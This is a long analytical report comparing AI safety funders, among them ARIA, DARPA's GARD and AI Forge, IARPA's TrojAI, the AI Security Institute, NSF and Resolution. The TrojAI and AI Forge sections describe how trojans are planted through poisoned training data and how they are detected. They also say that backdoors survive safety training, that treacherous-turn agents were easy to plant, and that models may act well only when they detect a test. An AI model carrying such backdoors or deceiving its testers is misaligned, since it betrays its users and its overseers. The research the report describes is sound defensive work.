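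The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms of the grants. Exploratory projects can receive up to $300,000 and more ambitious ones up to $1m, over one or two years. If every team received the $1m maximum, the money would cover only ten teams. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply by 8 August, and companies could join a project but not lead it. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and the funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

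This is a sensible subject for shared funding. No company can study the whole problem using only its own agents, and each has little reason to pay for research that protects its rivals' customers. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems and miss others. Its selection criteria therefore include additionality, meaning whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to do the work.

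However, the funders also had a strong influence on the questions. They based the call on three papers, all of which came from the funders themselves:

- Google DeepMind's paper on how AGI might emerge from a network of less capable systems
- ARIA's thesis for Scaling Trust, its programme on secure cooperation between agents
- the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks

A company with a commercial interest in AI agents therefore helped decide which questions about their safety to fund. None of the four priorities covers whether companies should delay releasing agents until the risks are better understood, though a good study of how networks fail could provide evidence on this. The call also excludes research focused on advocating a specific policy, most likely because American law limits political work by charities, not because of pressure from Google.

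The organisation that pays for a project may also add "additional limitations or guidance", which the parties must write into the award. It therefore matters who pays for each project, but the partners' announcements do not break down the $10m. ARIA should publish its own contribution, the projects it supports and any conditions on them. It should also make sure its teams can publish their results without a partner's approval.

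### The dispute over American investors

ARIA pays most of its activation partners to help scientists start companies, which is not Google DeepMind's role. On 8 September, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Fisher about these partners. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most were American. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), he feared they would become "acquisition partners", helping investors abroad to profit from the best of ARIA's inventions. He saw the real difficulty as turning research into businesses, not finding investors for British discoveries.

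Fisher replied that ARIA required these investors to set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She said they had the experience to get companies through the "valley of death", the stage at which many research projects fail to become products. She thought a company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from, and that persuading companies to stay in Britain was not ARIA's responsibility alone.

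One of these partners is Fifty Years, an American venture capital firm. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* describes how the two launched a British version of the firm's 5050 programme for scientists and engineers. Seth Bannon, a founding partner, told ARIA (2026) that nobody else was willing to support such risky work before a company existed. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but few investors pay for work at that stage. ARIA had almost 200 applications from potential partners, so it could probably have chosen more British ones if that had been its priority.

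Fisher's conditions restrict where the partners spend the money, but apparently not who eventually buys the companies. Drayson's concern is therefore reasonable as far as the British economy is concerned. ARIA could help settle the argument by publishing how many of the companies it supports move abroad or sell to foreign buyers.

Foreign ownership matters less for AI safety, because a verified firewall protects a British water company whoever owns the firm that makes it. But a buyer could take a useful safety tool off the market or keep it for itself. ARIA's cybersecurity call reduces that danger by requiring teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

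### How much influence do the companies have?

ARIA needs some of these ties because AI companies know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. Researchers with a commercial licence can use a model much as any customer would, but they usually need the developer's help to study a closed model's internals or test it without its safeguards. Partners can also share the cost.

The main risk is that companies shape which questions researchers ask. This can happen without improper pressure, because researchers choose topics for which they can get models, data and money. The multi-agent call is the clearest public example, but even there the influence was open and two non-profit organisations shared it.

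There is no public evidence that Clifford steered ARIA's money or research towards Anthropic. The redirection of Safeguarded AI is the most obvious decision to check, because it replaced research at a planned independent non-profit with a greater reliance on commercial models. But ARIA cancelled the non-profit's award eight months before officials heard about Clifford's new job. In his account of the decision, David Dalrymple describes no role for Clifford and cites the rapid progress of frontier models, a reason outsiders could check.

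Even so, the redirection made ARIA more dependent on AI companies than any appointment did, because its teams could now struggle if a company raised its prices or withdrew a model.

Loss of trust is harder to measure. An openDemocracy opinion piece argued that Clifford's move undermined Britain's claim to want its own independent AI industry. It suggested that some of the technology sector's congratulations reflected his influence as a funder through ARIA. This is speculation about people's motives, but applicants do have a reason not to criticise the chair of an agency that might fund them. Times Higher Education reported that Fisher told the Lords it was "essential" that a chair should have no conflict that impeded ARIA.

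The government could show how well the safeguards worked by publishing ARIA's fortnightly reports, which should record how often Clifford had to step aside. But those reports cannot show whether ARIA would publish a finding that embarrassed a partner. Its AI programmes mostly develop tools and hardware, so ARIA has had few chances to do so. The containment test would provide one, because ARIA would have to decide whether to name the company if its model escaped from the verified software. Before the test begins, the agreement between them should guarantee ARIA's right to name it.

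## DARPA's present AI assurance research and AI Forge

America's security agencies already have users for their AI safety research, while ARIA has to find them. The armed forces and intelligence services buy AI systems, and their enemies have reason to make those systems fail, so they need AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as it should, even under attack. HACMS served the same clients by protecting real aircraft from hackers. GARD at DARPA and TrojAI at IARPA dealt with attacks on AI models themselves. DARPA's AI Forge, launched in June 2026, covers a much wider range of problems.

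### GARD and deceptive inputs

A carefully designed sticker can make an image classifier misidentify an object that a person would still recognise at once. In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences against such attacks. Most existing defences stopped one kind of attack and failed against new attacks designed to get around them. GARD's teams were to explain why models are so easy to deceive, build defences that would work against whole classes of attack, and develop a fair way to test those defences.

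The tests were probably GARD's most useful result. The teams released Armory, software that runs the same attacks against different defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of deceptive printed patches in real places. Researchers outside the programme could use both, much as outsiders had joined DARPA's speech recognition tests in the 1980s. But GARD did not produce a general defence. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the first research agenda for the new programme, still lists attackers who adapt and credible ways to measure robustness among its unsolved problems.

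### How TrojAI tested its detectors

Deceptive inputs exploit weaknesses that a model already has, but an attacker who can interfere with its training can add a new one, called a trojan or backdoor. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a traffic-sign classifier whose training images include a few stop signs with yellow squares, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The classifier still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests, but it misreads any stop sign with a yellow square. The square is the trigger, but an attacker can also choose a trigger that already exists in the world. IARPA (2024) gives the example of software that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing.

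IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started work the following year. Its clients often use models that somebody else trained, and they may never see the training data. The programme therefore asked whether an inspector could tell if a finished model contained a trojan. The final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tournament that worked like this:

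1. NIST and its partners trained many models, planted trojans in some of them and divided the models into three sets.
2. They released the first set, with the answers, so that the competing teams could build detectors.
3. NIST ran each detector on the second set, which it kept secret, and published the scores.
4. It used the third set, also secret, to check whether the teams had merely adjusted their detectors to suit the second. This was a real danger, because a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

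The testers made the task harder over time. In some later rounds, they released only one clean model and one trojaned model, because a real inspector might have little else to learn from.

IARPA had a clear question and a secret set of answers, but it still chose a poor measure at first. It scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of containing a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 9.2 when p is 0.9999, for the same mistake. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores but didn't find any more trojans. IARPA eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guesswork scores 0.5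 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The clients' needs are easiest to see in the cybersecurity rounds. In one, the testers trained models to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones, using 135 measurements of each file, such as its page count. They found the measurements that mattered most to a model trained on unaltered files, then changed between three and 30 of them in some of the harmless files. A model trained on the altered files could learn to treat the resulting pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and an attacker could then add that pattern to malware. The testers used only patterns that could occur in a working PDF. In a similar round on Android apps, the best existing detector they tried scored 0.87 overall but 0.62 against the hardest attack, which isn't much better than guessing.

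### What TrojAI found

The teams developed two main kinds of detector. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that would set off a trojan. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

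Neither method was good enough for large language models. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an idea, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make the traditional methods obsolete. The result looks even worse because the language-model rounds were easier than they might have been. Training every model from scratch would have cost too much, so the testers modified existing models, which a detector can compare with the originals.

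One experiment on language models gave much better scores, but the task was easier. The testers recorded the internal activity of 40 models with planted trojans as the models processed texts with and without the triggers. They then looked for a pattern that separated the two, a technique called linear probing. The best probe for each trojan had a median score of 0.993. However, the testers already knew the triggers, which someone inspecting a suspicious model would not. Such a probe could watch for a known trojan, but there is no obvious way to use it to find an unknown one.

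From 2022 the teams also tried to remove trojans, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. Their repairs reduced the danger, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model had no trojans left.

Some of the findings matter well beyond security. Models developed "natural trojans" without any attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. The testers also looked for treacherous turns, in which an AI agent behaves well until it has the opportunity to gain by behaving badly. None arose naturally in the environments they tried, but they found it easy to plant one. The result is modest, since those agents were far simpler than today's, but it shows an intelligence agency funding research on the kind of question that worries people who fear AGI.

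People who had run TrojAI or worked on it wrote the report, but they are more believable because they published so many disappointing results. The secret test sets also made it hard for a team to inflate its scores. However, NIST warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used, and a technique that worked on images often failed on language.

TrojAI also shows how a programme can keep its focus while the technology changes. When IARPA announced it, the latest language model was GPT-2. The teams could not start on modern language models until Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and they held a round on such models in April 2024. The delay was long and depended on a company's decision, but TrojAI's research question stayed the same throughout. IARPA could therefore add new kinds of model without rewriting the programme, whereas ARIA had to rewrite Safeguarded AI.

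### The origins of AI Forge

AI Forge began with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. One sentence called for a programme led by DARPA, working with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI. It also named three subjects:

- interpretability, which is the study of why an AI system does what it does
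- control, which covers ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set and to correct it when it strays
- adversarial robustness, meaning the ability to withstand deliberate attack

The White House thus chose the fields before the agency had designed anything, which is roughly what British ministers had refused to do in 2021. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to fill in the details. It brought together representatives of eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and officials from other parts of the government. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each field, which DARPA published on 1 June and planned to revise every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities will lead all the projects.

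DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), says these problems are neglected because they have no immediate commercial use. Matthew Marge, the program manager, argued that some research is difficult to pursue in a company or a university alone because it needs both the computing power of a large company and the patience of a university. This case is reasonable for interpretability research on the largest models, although several frontier companies have their own interpretability teams. It is less convincing for defences against hackers, which any company selling AI agents already needs.

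The companies at the workshop could have helped additionality by telling DARPA which problems they already planned to work on, so that it could leave those to them. They could also have harmed it by steering public money towards research they wanted but preferred not to pay for. DARPA says on its *AI Forge* web page that the programme will let companies "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The public could still benefit, because DARPA wants the results released under open-source licences, which would let the companies' competitors use them too.

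### Two of the challenges

One interpretability challenge is to develop methods that find the causes of a model's behaviour. Many existing methods find only correlations. For example, TrojAI's probes usually detected an active trojan by the fourth of the model's 32 layers, but the signal they picked up might have been a by-product of the trojan and not part of how it worked. A researcher could test this by erasing the signal while the model is running. If the trojan stops working and the model otherwise behaves normally, the signal was probably part of the cause.

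DARPA wants to extend tests like this to models in real use, so that an operator can predict how a mechanism will behave under stress and audit a decision afterwards. Prediction is a good target for a research programme because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. The work is difficult to scale, because a university team might trace one behaviour in one model within a year, whereas an operator would want to know about every behaviour that could cause an accident. The challenge's second purpose is to extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data, which might be valuable but is closer to capability research.

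A robustness challenge addresses how to protect a model during training, a problem that TrojAI mostly left out. Frontier developers train on more internet text than anyone can check, and DARPA points out that a small, fixed number of corrupted files may be enough to plant a backdoor. Adding more clean data would then give little protection. If an attack needed 300 files (an invented figure), they would make up 0.03% of a million files but only 0.00003% of a billion, so they would be harder to find but do the same damage.

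DARPA therefore wants ways to train a safe model on data that may be corrupt, including methods that provably limit the influence of bad files. One known approach is to divide the files into 100 groups, train a separate model on each group and use the answer that gets the most votes. If 70 models vote for one answer and 30 for another, an attacker would have to change 20 votes to force a tie. Each bad file belongs to one group and can corrupt only one model, so 19 bad files cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. But training 100 frontier models would be far too expensive, and each would learn from only a hundredth of the data. The research problem is to get a similar guarantee at an affordable cost.

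This work is needed because later training does not reliably remove backdoors from a model. Reese and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which language models kept their backdoors through standard safety training, and training against bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better.

### Money and awards

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, proposed several awards a year for projects lasting up to a year and worth from $750,000 to $3m or more each. Nearly 130 universities replied. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says the first round limited each project to $1.5m and let researchers ask for computing power on top.

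Neither the launch statement nor the request for information gives a total budget. At $1.5m each, one project on each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5m, about 0.5% of DARPA's annual budget. DARPA could easily afford that, but "several" awards a year would leave most of the challenges without a project. By comparison, IARPA had four teams working on a single question for years.

The selection process also differs from DARPA's usual model. A non-profit, Riverside Research, collects the applications, and a governing council chooses which teams present their ideas and which win. Ilan Gur's argument that committees narrow the range of research an agency funds seems to apply here. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so administrators must first choose among their own researchers and may well prefer a safe candidate. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead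 a project.

According to GovSignals' *AI Forge* page, the first round has closed. As of early December, DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners, and the programme's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Each project runs for 12 months, so the first results are unlikely before late 2027.

DARPA has already revised the list. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows nine challenges for the second round, in four groups. The new group, AI assurance, includes how to check scientific results from systems that know more than any human expert. Another challenge is how to control AI systems that do research and development by themselves, which the first list covered only in passing.

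Some of the nine challenges are very broad, so having nine rather than 15 does not necessarily make the focus tighter. One is to keep AI secure and available "through compromise and disruption", which could describe most of computer security. Frequent revision keeps the list up to date and should spare DARPA the kind of surprise that Safeguarded AI faced. But it may also discourage work that needs more than a year, because a team that wants to continue must apply again, and its subject may no longer be on the list.

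### Risks that the clients leave out

The first list covers more risks to the public than might be expected from a military client, as a comparison with some common concerns about AI shows.

| Risk | Place in the first list |
|---|---|
| A model behaves well only because it has detected a test | Included |
| An attacker plants a backdoor in the training data | Included |
| An agent pursues goals its operator never intended | Included |
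| An enemy takes over some of the agents in a group | Included |
| Agents from different companies collude with no attacker involved | Not mentioned |
| A member of the public uses a model to help make a weapon | Not mentioned |
| Somebody strips the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | Not mentioned |
| A chatbot manipulates its users or treats some of them unfairly | Not mentioned |
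| The operator gives a harmful order | Not mentioned |

The overlap exists because the armed forces now want to use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. A general who relies on an AI agent has as much reason as a hospital that uses one to worry that the agent is deceiving its testers.

The 15 challenges cover harm to the operator and the mission much better than harm to other people. DARPA defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, but a system that did this perfectly would also obey a commander who wanted to break the law. The public has an interest in systems that refuse some orders, and none of the challenges addresses how to build them.

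The military client's influence is clearest in a challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment. An enemy could slowly corrupt such a system by feeding it bad data, and one sensible response would be to avoid using these systems where lives depend on them. DARPA rules this out at the start, stating that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". This may be correct for an army whose enemies change tactics every week, but a public funder with no military client could have asked whether it was true.

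DARPA did not explain the omissions in its launch statement. It argued more generally that AI Forge should complement commercial research by concentrating on needs specific to national security, and that the results could eventually benefit the whole field. On this view, a chatbot's effect on its users is a matter for the company that sells it or for another part of government. Other bodies cover some of the gaps. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But testing for a danger does not show how to remove it, and companies have the weakest incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

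DARPA also openly wants AI to spread, and expects AI Forge's research to speed up its adoption by industry and federal agencies. This is close to what sceptics fear from publicly funded safety research. If the research works, the armed forces will give AI more dangerous jobs. The research could still reduce accidents, since the armed forces seem likely to use these systems anyway, but DARPA should then judge its success by how the systems perform in use as well as by how many organisations adopt them.

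None of this makes the security focus a mistake. TrojAI had a clear question because its clients regularly used other people's models, though its eventual findings were probably not what they wanted. AI Forge has similar clients, but it has 13 government sponsors and a far longer list of questions, few of which have a test as definite as TrojAI's secret models. DARPA could recover some of that clarity by choosing two or three challenges for each round, paying several teams to work on each challenge, and asking NIST to set the test before it awards the money.

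## Specialist institutes and private funders as the alternative

America's armed forces will pay for research on the AI they intend to use. Much other AI safety research has no such customer, so it needs a funder willing to pay for work that benefits others. ARIA could be that funder, but so could Britain's AI Security Institute, America's National Science Foundation (NSF) and private donors, who now give far more to AI safety than ARIA does.

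### Why companies may spend too little

Safety knowledge costs much more to discover than to copy. Suppose a method for catching AI systems that deceive their users would cost £10m to develop and be worth £4m to each of five companies (the figures are invented). The companies would gain £20m in total, but none would spend £10m alone to gain £4m. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the published paper.

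Economists find that intangible assets, such as algorithms, produce benefits that spill over to other firms more often than other assets do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research for this reason, and that public grants "remain essential". It also proposes that governments could require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer that the companies own jointly, which would then have a reason to fund research for all of them.

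Companies also escape many of the consequences when their products hurt outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI that makes fake intimate images of real people, who bear the harm. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10m, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual output per head. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work. Jones's estimate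 is a good argument for spending much more than today, but it doesn't favour any particular funder.

The public-good argument also applies to countries. If ARIA publishes a useful safety tool, British taxpayers pay the whole cost but get only a small part of the benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of the wider risks.

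### Why companies may pay anyway

Developers do have a commercial reason to make their products safe, since few businesses want a chatbot that insults their customers or gives them bad legal advice. The main technique for improving chatbots' behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on it, even though competitors could copy what they published.

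Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this incentive. One developer rents its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The developer can pay for safety training that helps all of them, and each business can pay for extra training that helps only itself. Accidents cost the businesses money, and that cost falls as the amount of safety data grows:

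cost per unit of output = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive an imperfectly trained model's mistakes are, and β measures how quickly the model learns. If β is 0.5, each halving of the cost of mistakes requires four times as much data.

The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it bargains with the businesses over fees and captures only part of what they gain. If training that cost £6m were worth £10m to the businesses but added only £5m to the fees, the developer would not do it.

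Tsoy's model covers common mistakes such as toxic language, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents don't damage the developer's reputation, although making the developer liable for them gives similar results. The market therefore seems likely to pay to fix faults that customers notice, but less likely to pay to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

Developers have advantages in some of this research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* points out that outsiders often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. But it accepts that AI companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, including theory that might matter if today's methods stop working. This admission is more persuasive than the first point because OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own role favourably.

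The companies' record is uneven. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic the highest grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Leading developers and philanthropists also have a joint fund for outside research, but it had raised only a little over $10m since late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about what one would expect from the public-good argument.

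Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on safety internally. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the companies' publications by title, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications was falling. As its author admits, this method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, and Anthropic may just be publishing more about its products.

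### How much money is there?

No published total for AI safety funding covers governments, companies and donors together. The best recent guide is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Its figures for the main private funders add up to about $566m in 2025 and an expected $1.85bn in 2026. These totals include training courses and policy work as well as research, and they count some money twice when one funder gives to another. They exclude government grants and companies' internal research. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9m for all AI safety spending in 2017.

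More than half of the expected 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351m in 2025. The funder expected to exceed $1bn in 2026 and committed $352m in August alone.

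Some of the other forecasts are less certain. Manifund expects $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation was finalising grants worth at least $130m, but by November it had not published a list of them.

This growth weakens the case for ARIA. Safeguarded AI's £59m is about $79m at recent exchange rates. That was nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024, when ARIA launched the programme, but less than 8% of what it expected to commit in 2026. A safety project that ARIA turned down in 2024 might have found no other funder, but a similar project today could apply to several.

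### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. The AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, with more than £15m from several funders. The UK government justified it partly by arguing that a lack of trust is a barrier to using AI, and that solving alignment would remove it. Sceptics worry that safety research will remove this barrier, so moving the research from ARIA to a specialist institute would not answer their objection.

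The UK AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. They helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 awards from the fund, which had grown to £27m, an average of £450,000 per project.

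One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who had been Safeguarded AI's scientific director. It is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. ARIA's approach is similar, with an AI that finds proofs and a separate program that checks them. LawZero's components communicate in ordinary language, however, which makes the reasoning easier for people to follow but the checks less exact. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives might control AI systems, and two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

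The UK AI Security Institute has not yet reported any research results, which is unsurprising after less than a year. More worryingly, the institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". Several members of the project's team, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have left to found Resolution, and their departure may have made another round difficult.

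ARIA is one of the project's funders, so it already pays a specialist body to choose some safety research. OpenAI supplied £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. OpenAI said its grant did not influence the selection process. Companies have at least as large a role in this fund as in ARIA's multi-agent call, where their role raised questions about influence.

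### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation's programme was smaller and more conventional. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20m over two years for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, with about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5m over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5m.

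NSF staff made the decisions, usually after consulting three to ten outside experts. Open Philanthropy could watch the process and read anonymous reviews, but its employees could not take part in any proposal. These rules are stricter than the ones ARIA and its partners have published for their multi-agent call, and ARIA could easily copy them.

The programme also had an unusually good rule for separating safety from capability research. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. This rule addresses a problem Ren and colleagues found, which is that many safety scores rise as models become more capable. Applicants also had to define what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it.

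The first round paid for 11 projects, at a total cost of $10.9m. Three of those listed in the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* are close to ARIA's original idea:

- Princeton is building a supervisor that watches what a robot or self-driving car does and intervenes when necessary.
- The universities of Illinois and South Carolina are working on a new version of Simplex, a design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more advanced one becomes dangerous.
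- Virginia Tech and Berkeley are studying how AI that helps run power systems copes with rare events.

These projects weaken Dalrymple's claim that very little research of this kind existed. They began before ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, and peer reviewers, who are thought to be too cautious to support such ideas, helped select them. However, each project deals with a particular kind of system, whereas Dalrymple wanted a method that would work in many fields.

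The NSF has archived its call for proposals. The first projects were due to run for up to four years, so it is too early to assess them fully. The NSF requires a public report on each project within 120 days of the grant's end, which should make the results easier to find than those of many private grants.

### Resolution

Resolution is a single organisation, not a grant programme. Irving started it with colleagues from the AI Security Institute and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how AI models learn. It was first called Sequent but is not the London start-up of that name, which sells software verification.

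Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108m of the grant is unconditional. The other $52m depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Even the unconditional part is larger than the budget of Safeguarded AI. Coefficient Giving held no open competition and confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the money to other researchers.

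Resolution's founders hope to find reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it, instead of correcting faults as they appear. One aim is to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks, so it plans to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. Such a proof would not by itself show how much training is enough, a weakness ARIA also accepted when it relaxed its standard for verifiers.

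Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several approaches at once. In one, called debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. A theorist might prove that debate is safe once the systems have learned the best strategy, but the proof would be useless if ordinary training never taught it to them. Specialists in how models learn could find out whether it does. Resolution thinks such problems would take far longer to solve if theorists and these specialists worked in separate organisations and compared notes every six months.

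Resolution's research directors will have wide freedom to choose their subjects and staff, much like ARIA's programme directors. They will all work on alignment, so they should be able to criticise one another's plans, as Bonvillian recommended for ARIA. Resolution has had little time to produce results, and it admits that all its approaches could fail. It also relies on AI to do much of the research, and is not confident that this will work in time.

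### How a general agency compares

The table compares how ARIA and the alternatives work in practice.

| Funder | Who chooses the research | Time to a decision | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | A programme director | Nearly six months after the cybersecurity call opened, no teams named | Commercial licence with Anthropic; partnership with Google DeepMind |
| AI Security Institute | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | About seven months from opening | Priority access to leading models |
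| NSF | Its own staff, after peer review | Target of six months from the deadline | Researchers make their own arrangements |
| Coefficient Giving, for Resolution | Resolution's research directors | Six weeks for the whole grant | Depends on talks with companies |

The AI Security Institute has the strongest combination of expertise and access. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff to work on AI, while ARIA has 86 staff in total for programmes from plants to robots. Resolution has excellent researchers, but it expects companies to demand good security before sharing their newest models, and some may refuse. It stayed outside the companies partly so that it could warn the public if it found that alignment was failing. That independence could make companies less willing to give it access.

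ARIA is no longer unusual in deciding quickly or trusting one person's judgement. Coefficient Giving now usually requires two signatures for a grant, the investigator's and one other, which is the number the government promised for ARIA in 2021. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10m for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, also private, lets about 40 people each award a maximum of $400,000 to $500,000, according to Manifund. An odd idea that a review panel would reject therefore has several possible backers, at least if it concerns catastrophic risks, the focus of most of these donors.

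ARIA is more publicly accountable, though less so than the NSF. MPs can question its chief executive, and it publishes accounts and programme theses, but it is exempt from freedom of information requests. It also does not seem to be the government's main answer to the dangers of advanced AI. When an MP asked in January 2026 what ministers were doing to develop safety mechanisms for AGI, the reply published on Parallel Parliament described the AI Security Institute's work and did not mention ARIA.

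Private donors have no similar duty to explain themselves. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database left out the $160m grant to Resolution, though both organisations had announced it. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher because of his public statements. A public agency might also withdraw support for that reason, but MPs could ask it to explain the decision.

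Resolution also depends on one donor at first, though it hopes to find others later. This is a choice, since another safety non-profit, FAR.AI, raised more than $30m from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution thinks AI safety organisations may soon receive large new donations through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic sells shares to the public. Both sources would grow with the companies' value, which could leave safety researchers relying on money from the firms they may need to criticise. Public money could be valuable for that reason alone, provided the public funder stays independent of the companies.

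The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so ministers have more control over it than over ARIA and can change its priorities without approval from outside the department. ARIA's legal protection makes it a better place for research that ministers might lose interest in, although ARIA could lose interest too.

More money from any of these funders may achieve less than expected, because experienced researchers are scarce. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution admits that it may be competing with other safety organisations for the same staff. A general agency would therefore add little by funding a third team of alignment specialists, but could add more by bringing in mathematicians and engineers new to AI safety, as Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project have both tried to do.

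### What only ARIA has funded

Most of ARIA's safety work has a close equivalent elsewhere. The NSF funded work on supervisors and backup controllers, investors are backing companies that use AI to verify software, and several partners share the cost of the multi-agent research. The £18m secure non-profit would have been unusual, but ARIA cancelled it.

The clearest exception is the Safeguarded AI toolkit. None of the other funders has paid for both a common modelling language and shared proof-checking software. A company has little reason to develop a language that its competitors can use for free, and a project of this size would exceed the NSF's $1.5m limit. Resolution is studying how AI systems learn and does not plan to build detailed models of the world around them.

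This is a real contribution, but ARIA may not be the only funder of this work for long. The OpenAI Foundation advertised for a director of formal methods in 2026 but later removed the advertisement. The toolkit is also unproven, and nobody has yet used it to make a frontier model safer.
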